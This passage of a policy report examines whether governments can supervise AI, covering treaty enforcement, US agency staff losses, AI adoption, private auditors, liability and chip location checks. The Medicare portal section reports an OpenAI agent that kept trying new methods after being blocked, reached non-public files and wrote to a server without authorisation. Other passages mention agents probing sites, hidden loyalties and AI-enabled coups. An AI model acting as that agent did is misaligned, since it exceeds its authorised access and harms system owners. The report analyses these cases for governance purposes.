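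The price was low partly because most production had already stopped. Russian output fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 tonnes in 1998, according to World Bank figures, presumably in large part because the economy had shrunk. The donors were paying to keep idle factories from restarting.

The companies received their money only after confirmation that the plants had closed, and the World Bank was to monitor them for another five years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). Russia ended CFC production on 20 December 2000, after missing its targets for both 1999 and 2000 (decision of the treaty's parties, published by UNEP).

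It is easier for outsiders to pay a weak state to close something than to pay it to guard something. An inspector can confirm that a factory has closed, but a uranium store has to be guarded every night. The Russian government still had to ban the production of ozone-depleting substances and enforce the ban. Some of the donors' money went to its agencies for this purpose, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*.

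### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

By 2010 the treaty had banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Old foam and appliances still leak it, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed since 2013, which suggested someone was making the gas again (Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*).

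In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, as team members explain in Dialogue Earth. They used frequent air measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the concentration of the gas jumps, researchers use a computer model of the winds to work out where that air has been. With enough readings, they can estimate how much gas a region emits without entering the country.

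About half of the global increase came from illegal production in eastern China, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The Chinese government cracked down after the studies and other investigations. World emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–18 to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, which Science News describes as comparable to 2008–12. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) used the same two stations to track the region's emissions in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*. Rigby says in *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* that these emissions fell at the same time as the global total. The timing is good evidence that enforcement worked, but it doesn't show which raids or closures mattered.

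Foreign scientists detected the breach, but Chinese officials had to find the factories and shut them down. If China had been as weak as Russia was in 1998, the same measurements might have revealed the breach without leading to any closures. Foreign pressure probably affected China's willingness to act more than its ability, because the state already had the police and inspectors it needed.

Even detection was slow and incomplete. The first warning was published five years after CFC-11 emissions began to rise, and the monitoring stations could not locate the source of roughly half of the increase. The parties to the treaty have since begun to extend monitoring to regions that the network covered poorly. AI offers no equally good signal, because a data centre's heat and power use don't reveal what it is computing, whereas CFC-11 drifts across borders and has no natural source.

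### American agencies in 2025

Technical agencies in the United States lost staff in 2025, although the country was nowhere near collapse. Cuts removed some people permanently, and then a government shutdown sent many of the rest home from 1 October to 12 November because Congress had not passed a budget. In the terms used earlier, the cuts reduced capacity, while the shutdown mostly suspended the authority to spend money and left staff in their jobs.

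The federal workforce shrank by 10 per cent in 2025, and science agencies lost about 12 to 30 per cent of their jobs (APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026)). Roughly 154,000 people accepted an offer to resign and leave at a later date, according to Eos (2026). More than 700 people left the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI testing centre, but only about 80 of them took that offer. NIST had 3,426 staff just before the shutdown, so it probably lost about one in six.

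The numbers are a poor guide to which skills NIST lost. Axios (2025) reported that the agency fired 73 recent hires in March 2025, of whom 42 worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies and none were technical staff. But technical staff then left too. Cybersecurity Dive describes one round of departures in which a senior group leader and roughly ten others left NIST's computer security division. An agency can't choose who resigns, and people with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily. Russian nuclear sites lost reliable guards to security firms in much the same way, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has lost leading chip specialists.

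Federal law lets an agency without a budget continue only certain work, such as protecting life and property. Agencies' contingency plans therefore show which functions officials considered essential. Most of the figures below show planned staffing rather than how many people actually worked.

| Agency | Staff due to keep working | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1,183 of 3,426 (35%) | Friedman (2025), in *Shutdown plans* |
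| Energy Department | About 5,700 of 13,800 (41%) | Nuclear News' *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025) |
| National Institutes of Health | 22% | Garisto (2025) |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 36% | Garisto |
| Internal Revenue Service, from 8 October | 39,870 of about 74,000 (54%) | Partnership for Public Service's *Understanding the status of federal employees as the government shutdown continues* |

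Agencies with money left over from the previous year kept staff working longer, then sent them home in stages. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, kept everyone at work until 20 October, when it furloughed 1,400 employees and kept 400 working without pay. This was the first furlough in its 25 years (Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025)). It was also reviewing contractors' plans to reduce weapons sites to the minimum needed for safety and to protect property, according to CBS News' *Agency overseeing nuclear stockpile planning for deep staff cuts as shutdown continues*.

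A state under this kind of pressure keeps guarding what it has and puts off research, standards and testing. That makes sense for a few weeks, because a warhead store needs protection every day and a new standard can usually wait. But much of AI supervision is work that officials put off. The nuclear agency also tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and it might struggle to argue that these tests protect life as immediately as the law requires. Developers can still release models during a shutdown. Garisto notes that the paperwork for laying people off was one activity that could continue at every agency.

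Most of the damage from a shutdown ends when the staff come back, though some may look for steadier work. The damage from resignations lasts much longer. A new budget can restore a post at NIST fairly quickly, but a new group leader may take years to learn what the previous one knew.

### Chips and weights are not uranium

Uranium stays dangerous through decades of storage because its fissile isotope has a half-life of 700 million years. This makes guarding it expensive, but help is worthwhile even when it comes late. Security upgrades in 2008 still protected material that had been at risk since 1991, provided nobody had stolen it in the meantime.

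Chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. Suppose the performance of the best available chip doubles every two years (an illustrative rate). If smugglers obtained the best chip during a breakdown in controls, four years later it would have a quarter of the performance of the best chip then available. A government that recovers can therefore limit the damage by controlling the next generation of chips. Those controls would help less if the crucial models appeared during the breakdown, when the smuggled chips were most useful.

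Stolen model weights are harder to detect and recover than stolen nuclear material. A careful inventory could have shown that uranium was missing from Podolsk, but it would not reveal that someone had copied weights, because the original stays in place. Police in Munich could seize plutonium and put it back under guard, but finding one copy of a model does not recover the others. A stolen model will fall behind newer ones commercially, but if it can help someone make a weapon today, it can still do so in ten years. A repair effort like Nunn–Lugar, which took 17 years to finish its work on the warhead stores, would come far too late for weights stolen in the first week.

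Private ownership gives AI controls one advantage over Russia's nuclear controls. The Russian state owned the uranium and paid the guards, so when it ran out of money, the guards went hungry. Private companies own most advanced chips and the weights of the leading American models. They would keep paying for locks and security staff during a government shutdown because they would lose a fortune if someone stole the chips or weights. But this security protects the models only from outsiders. A company has no similar reason to restrain itself, and if the agency that supervises it has sent its experts home, the company may be the only one left checking its models.

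## How AI may strengthen or weaken the state

AI changes a government's capacity, though the plans covered so far in this report mostly treat that capacity as fixed while AI improves. An agency that has lost its experts might use AI to do some of their work, and AI can help officials find fraud or read safety reports faster. But AI companies also hire away skilled officials and sell tools that agencies come to depend on, and AI agents can break into government computers.

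### What the tools could do

Much government work consists of reading, comparing and sorting documents, which AI can do cheaply. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Lizka Vaintrob imagines the Bureau of Industry and Security using AI to monitor compliance with export controls, and the financial regulator using it to scan for early signs of market manipulation. A benefit office could also use AI to check each claim against several registers before paying it.

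The earlier example of fining a developer gives a rough idea of how much this might help. With five steps that each worked 70 per cent of the time, the chance of a fine was about 17 per cent. If AI raised the success rate of two steps, finding the problem and judging it correctly, to 90 per cent (an illustrative figure), the chance of a fine would rise to about 28 per cent. AI would do little for the other three steps, which depend on the company, the regulator's political leaders and the judges.

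*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation in which a government agency did not make full use of an AI model. A tax department used the model to detect fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it flagged did not exist. But the department acted on these findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following them up.

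The table applies the same reasoning to the four tasks that governance plans rely on. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Where AI could help | What would still limit the state |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Comparing records, spotting odd orders | Records that a company or another country withholds |
| Judging | Running many tests, reading long safety reports | Experts who can tell when the AI is wrong |
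| Compelling | Drafting requests and legal arguments | Legal powers and the will to use them |
| Paying | Matching applicants to registers, catching stolen identities | People who appear on no register |

### What governments have got from AI so far

American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This was 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, although clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the 2025 total. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses in health care, and the Social Security Administration listed 17 that support benefits and other services. Of the projects for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

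These figures count projects and don't show whether claims moved faster or inspectors found more. Two British trials of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, come closer to measuring results. In late 2024 the government gave it to 20,000 civil servants, who by their own estimate saved an average of 26 minutes a day. If the EU AI Office's 40 safety specialists saved as much, the office would gain the equivalent of about two more people. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

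AI seems to work best in government on narrow tasks where mistakes are easy to notice. The US Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Mistakes are harder to notice when AI judges a developer's safety argument, because a confident wrong answer can look just like a right one.

### Procedure and the adoption gap

Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, blames slow adoption largely on accumulated procedure. She describes a "cascade of rigidity" in which a law sets out a sensible safeguard and each layer of officials turns it into more specific instructions. Nobody gets into trouble for being too strict, so by the time the safeguard reaches the people who do the work, they have lost the discretion lawmakers meant them to have.

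Under federal information security law, a software team should choose the relevant controls from a list of about 300. The managers who must approve the software often can't judge that choice, so they make the team implement all 300. This can add months or years to the project and leaves less time to test whether the software is secure.

Pahlka expected President Biden's 2023 order on AI to have the same effect. The order required agencies to consult the public, study the effects on equity and let people opt out. Federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, and she thinks an AI tool is out of date after four months. Caution had already gone too far in one health data programme. An official there told researchers that certain contributors could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematics.

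The 2025 figures only partly support Pahlka's prediction. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but his budget office kept many of its structures, including risk rules for "high-impact" uses. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies went ahead with these projects without completing the safeguards. However, the inventory leaves out projects that officials gave up before starting, so it would miss much of the harm she describes.

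She recommends building competence and removing constraints rather than adding mandates. When congressional staff asked how to force an agency to perform better, she asked them what was keeping it from performing well, and they agreed that more flexible funding might help. She also points to Direct File, a tax-filing tool that the Internal Revenue Service built with its own team. In a survey, 90 per cent of users rated it excellent or above average. The Trump administration dropped it after two filing seasons, so even a capable team with a popular product depended on political will.

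Vaintrob thinks the gap between government and the private sector will probably widen. She expects the original obstacles, such as old computers and slow procurement, to persist, while companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better. She adds that even a constant delay produces a growing gap if AI improves faster than linearly. If the best tools double in capability every year and a government stays two years behind (both figures are illustrative), its tools score 1 when the best tools score 4, a gap of 3. Two years later, the scores are 4 and 16, a gap of 12.

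The government's tools are a quarter as capable in both years, though, so whether its position gets worse depends on what it uses them for. A tax auditor facing a company's AI adviser may care about the ratio, which has not changed, but an office that has to understand the newest model may fall further behind. Vaintrob also acknowledges that the gap may not widen if AI progress stalls or if adoption becomes a national priority.

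### Depending on the companies the state supervises

Agencies that lack their own experts buy AI from companies, including some that governance plans would regulate. Contractors took part in 72 per cent of the deployed federal uses of AI for which Brookings had details. Outsourcing also weakens an agency's grasp of its own work. Pahlka found in 2020 that none of the 5,000 staff at California's unemployment department understood how its computer systems worked together. When officials like these want to know what AI could do for them, they ask their vendors, and the conversation turns to a new contract.

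Hiring could reduce this dependence, but federal hiring has fallen. In 2024, agencies posted 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, they posted only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The workforce cuts of 2025 may also have removed AI specialists hired under Biden, because new employees on probation are the easiest to dismiss.

Pahlka doubts that pay is the main obstacle, because agencies mostly need people who can use existing models rather than build new ones. This is convincing for a benefit office but less so for an office that tests frontier models, as the EU AI Office's hiring troubles suggest.

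Vaintrob warns that a supplier can use its position to gain special advantages and avoid oversight, and she recommends keeping the officials who buy AI separate from those who regulate it. A critical reader of her essay thinks she should have discussed the dangers of government dependence more thoroughly. Dependence is already a practical problem. The US Defense Department reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and soon afterwards fought the company over contract terms. A regulator that relied on one developer's model to read safety reports would have a similar problem, because a dispute with that developer could leave it without the tool it needed to pursue the dispute.

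### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, though no one had told it to attack anything. OpenAI was testing whether an internal model could find figures on public spending on medicines. The figures were on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent tried other methods until it reached non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026).

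The government did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it during its own review in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to the public mailbox for software vulnerabilities. The two sides first discussed the technical details on 22 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Emails and texts have since revealed delays within the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

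The known damage is small. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments. Investigators have found no evidence that the agent reached personal data. By comparison, a 2022 breach at Medibank, a private insurer, compromised the personal and health data of about 9.7 million people.

The breach matters more as evidence that public computer systems are weak. The portal was old, and the government has since switched it off, but most governments have many old systems like it, and an AI agent can probe them repeatedly at little cost. Diario TI reports that Transluce, a research group, found agents probing three other sites for weaknesses in May and June, though it saw no sign of a successful break-in. Each incident also takes up staff time. Australia set up a task force to investigate the breach, review its own security and check whether its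 laws cover what AI agents do. Governments could use AI to find such weaknesses first, though they would still need people to fix them. Vaintrob suggests that CISA, the depleted American cybersecurity agency, use AI to test systems continuously.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Even if AI makes a government more capable, it may give the government less reason to serve the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in the army. A government that wants a productive workforce has reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on soldiers and police officers has reason to keep their loyalty.

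AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI does most of the work in the economy, the government will raise more of its money from AI profits and less from wages. The government may also need fewer officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out, and citizens would find it harder to follow or challenge what the government did. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states do and because it saves money. They do not assume that anyone plans this outcome.

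Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other resources rather than taxes on their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing what AI models produce, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political say. These cases suggest instead that people the state no longer needs may still receive money but have trouble insisting on it. Norway complicates the comparison because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that predate the oil money can evidently survive it, though Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers.

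This argument is about political will more than capacity, which may well grow in the meantime. *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) expects the states that rebuild their bureaucracies around AI to gain power, and one of its scenarios is a world of highly effective governments with authoritarian values. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) finds that rivalry over AI led the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore to strengthen their states. Wang chose four countries where capacity had grown, so the study can't show how often rivalry fails to have this effect. The capacity these states built is also mainly for competing in AI, and a ministry that is good at funding data centres may know very little about testing models.

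### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses society. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and society grow stronger together.

Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could either strengthen or weaken the state. A government could use it to analyse camera feeds and payment records continuously, and so watch far more of what people do. Private groups could use it to create false identities and financial structures too intricate for officials to follow. For instance, a smuggler evading export controls could use a good model to produce convincing paperwork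 for every middleman in the chain.

Cheap monitoring can also make old laws harsher without changing their text. Suppose the fine for a minor offence is €200 and the police catch one offender in a hundred. The expected fine per offence is €2. If cameras and AI catch everyone, it rises to €200. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which in 2022 had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. They note that automated enforcement may also expose badly written laws and force legislators to fix them.

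A more extreme danger is that a few people use AI to take over the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government. AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace reluctant staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a takeover.

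Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on how past coups worked and on guesses about future models. But the proposed precautions would be sensible anyway. They include AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems for more than one institution. The audits themselves require government capacity, because a government without skilled testers would have to take the developer's word that a model had no hidden loyalty.

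### Which capacity to build

Advice to build state capacity should specify which kinds, because some, such as an automated police force that can break up protests, could endanger the people they are meant to protect. AI governance mostly needs staff who cannot do this, such as engineers who test frontier models, export analysts, tax auditors and people who keep benefit registers. Registers and financial records need more care, because a government can also use them to find its critics.

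Limiting state power also takes capacity. Vaintrob notes that if only some parts of government learn to use AI, power may shift towards them even if nobody intends it. An agency that reviews a million records with AI can overwhelm a court or parliamentary committee that reads them by hand. Legislatures, courts and inspectors general therefore need their own AI tools and technical staff at about the same time as the agencies they oversee. Automated enforcement also calls for lower fines and a person who can excuse harmless offences.

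Every additional check takes time, and Pahlka's examples show how sensible checks can pile up until nothing works. A government could keep the strictest checks for uses such as policing and surveillance, and impose fewer on an office that summarises safety reports.

### Whether AI can help in time

Governance plans require governments to have the capacity to supervise AI before the most dangerous models arrive, or at the latest while they are arriving. The progress that makes models dangerous may also give governments better tools to supervise them, but those tools could come too late.

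The federal budget process alone makes it hard for agencies to adopt AI quickly. According to Brookings, agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. An agency that decides in late 2026 that it needs a new AI system has missed the start of planning for the year that begins in October 2027. It would ordinarily get the money in October 2028, and would then have to buy the system, approve its security and train staff. A special technology fund can pay sooner, and has supported more than 60 projects across 34 agencies, but critics say its application process is difficult.

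A crisis might speed up government adoption of AI. Vaintrob suggests that outsiders prepare tools and emergency teams of experts for a government that suddenly wants them. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use those tools during the crisis, which might take as long as developing their own. Experts on standby seem more useful than tools, provided the experts already have security clearances. Haste also brings the dangers described above, since an agency in a hurry will test less, accept the supplier's terms and hand over more decisions than it otherwise would.

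AI is most likely to strengthen the state in routine work, at agencies that already have good records and staff who know how to use the results. It is least likely to help agencies judge frontier models, because they need experts to check the AI's advice and have few of them. Governments can take most of the slow preparatory steps with today's technology, such as cleaning up their records, clearing experts in advance, and signing contracts that let them change suppliers.

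## Auditors, insurers and hardware in place of the state

If governments can't hire enough experts, and AI can't yet do their work, governance plans could rely less on government. Private firms could test models, insurers could charge reckless developers more, and chips could carry devices that confirm their location. Each would spare officials some work. How much that helps depends on which of the four tasks (finding out, judging, compelling and paying) stay with the state, and whether a weak state can manage them.

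### Regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments license private regulators instead of writing detailed rules themselves. (Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.) Every AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each regulator would decide how to achieve them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because one that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

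Under this proposal, private regulators would do most of the daily investigating and judging. But the government would still have to set the targets, test whether the private regulators meet them, and make companies sign up. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark say that governments would need the technical expertise to evaluate private regulators and make the threat of losing a licence credible. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such a market, assumes a government strong enough to make AI companies use a regulator.

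A private regulator has a reason to be lenient, since its clients can leave for an easier one. Suppose leniency brings in an extra $20 million and the licence is worth $100 million. The government then needs a better than one in five chance of catching a lenient regulator and revoking its licence to deter leniency, by the formula given earlier. Officials who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one have almost no chance of doing so.

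Outcome targets also work better for cars than for frontier models, because car accidents are common enough to count. Suppose good supervision leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and bad supervision leaves 1 per cent (again illustrative). After ten years, the good regulator would have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the bad one 90 per cent. The record would hardly help officials tell the two regulators apart, so officials would have to judge each one's methods, which is much of the work they hoped to hand over.

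Existing standards don't help much with this. Hadfield and Clark point out that the international management standard for AI requires companies to set objectives and assess impacts but leaves the technical details to them. China's standard for generative AI is more specific. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. An inspector can easily check these figures, but a model could meet them and still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

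Clark and Hadfield suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This would greatly reduce the government's work in overseeing the many businesses that build products on AI, but it would help much less with frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Clark and Hadfield also warn that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators.

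They also discuss two failures of mixed public and private regulation: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

### California's auditors

California has started with a milder version. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend auditors that mislead it or lose their independence. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

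AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may do the audits the law covers. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Auditors would do the testing and reading, but the state would still need some of the same expertise to recognise a competent auditor. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Auditors' fees should cover part of that, but the upper figure is about what the federal testing centre receives for all its work. Business groups opposed that version of the register partly because AI auditing lacked accepted standards and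 qualified people.

SB 813 lets a developer pay its own auditor at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, and they ended up needing more public supervision. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies and put it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

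### What the SEC does behind FINRA

FINRA, the industry body for American stockbrokers, has become a popular template for AI oversight. Brokerage firms fund it, and it writes rules for them, examines them and fines them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan along these lines, which the treasury secretary had helped develop.

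FINRA relies heavily on the state. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it. The SEC approves most of its important rule changes, inspects it and hears appeals from firms it has punished. The SEC can also revoke FINRA's registration, or investigate and sue brokers directly. The SEC has more than 4,000 staff for this and its other work.

US courts may not let private regulators operate without substantial government supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not hold that power without government oversight. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would presumably face the same objection.

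No American agency has comparable powers over frontier AI. CAISI tests models but can't give orders. The SEC knows how to supervise an industry body, but its staff are experts in markets and would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers but no industry body beneath it to do the routine work.

A FINRA for AI would also need protection against spying that FINRA does not need. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by two former government AI officials and a colleague, warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. It would probably need help from the intelligence agencies, as the developers do. The article recommends that industry money pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what counts as safe.

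### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. An evaluator who works inside the company could read training logs, try unreleased models and talk to engineers while they are still making decisions. This access would help most with training runs, which outsiders otherwise learn about late or not at all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and limits how long each one stays so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The commission can shut a plant down if it needs to act on what they find. A private evaluator who finds something alarming at an AI company can tell the company, and the public if the contract allows it, but has no agency with similar power to report to.

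Private evaluators may also depend on the developer for their tools. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but a company could make the next investigation harder by providing less free access. A government could reduce the problem by paying such bills itself, though a single bill of this size would take about 4 per cent of CAISSI's yearly budget.

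The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that companies currently grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Embedded evaluators would therefore need a legal right to stay, to see what they ask for and to report dangers to someone with the power to act.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

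The companies promise four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess it. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

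The accord sets up no public monitoring. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* reports that they can choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and that they face no stated penalty for breaking their commitments. The president's Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities, a much broader subject than whether the six companies have kept their promises. Its report is due by about the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

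The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", may have some effect even without penalties. Investors, journalists and members of Congress can now ask each company who its outside auditor is and what the board committee has heard. The Federal Trade Commission might also be able to treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice, but its staff would have to find the breach and want to bring the case. The signatories accept that turning their commitments into law may make sense later. If Congress does so, it will have to decide who checks the auditors, because the accord doesn't specify this.

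### Courts, insurers and losses nobody can pay

A court can punish a careless developer without a specialist regulator. If companies expect to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to prevent it. Liability also depends less on political will than regulation does, because an injured person can sue even when the president and the regulators aren't interested.

Liability still depends on capable courts. A claimant normally has to show that the model caused the harm and that the developer was careless. Judges must therefore be able to make the company hand over its records and to understand experts who disagree about them. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards counts as evidence in such a case but does not settle it. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an earlier version would have presumed that a certified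 developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. That would have spared judges some technical work, but it could also have protected a careless developer that a certifier had approved without proper checks.

Liability breaks down when the harm is larger than the company. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, H the harm and A everything the company owns, the most it can expect to pay is

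p × min(H, A).

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm (all figures are illustrative). The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $500 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The problem gets worse if courts find the company liable only some of the time, and in the most extreme disasters nobody would be left to sue.

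Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized losses. Insurers would inspect developers and charge the risky ones more, taking over some of the work of judging risk from the state. But insurers have little experience from which to price an AI catastrophe, and limited money to cover one. American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share a further pool of roughly $16 billion. If losses exceed both, Congress has to decide what to do. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant had unlimited liability by law, but after the 2011 disaster the government had to take control of the company and advance the money for compensation.

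The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where things could easily have gone much worse. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened. This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and even frontier developers disagree about such estimates.

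### Devices built into chips

Hardware could help officials find out what chips are doing, and might enforce some limits automatically. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms and rates their readiness on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism already has working versions, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

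The mechanisms that are ready to use include cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspections, all of which need people to run them or act on the results. The devices that could save officials the most work are further from being ready.

| Device | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Location check using software | Near-term |
| Location check with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
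| Meter that counts a chip's operations | Requires R&D |
| Licence that a chip needs in order to keep running | Requires R&D |
| Switching off a chip remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within

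c × t ÷ 2

of the server, where c is the speed of light. That is about 150 kilometres for each millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could run the check.

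This is cheap compared with hiring hundreds of export agents, and probably the best value of the substitutes, but it would still leave work for the agents. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or in a smuggler's warehouse. If 1 per cent of a million chips stopped replying in a year (an illustrative figure), officials would have 10,000 chips to trace. That is more than five times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025, although one visit can cover many chips. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't tell officials who is renting it over the internet.

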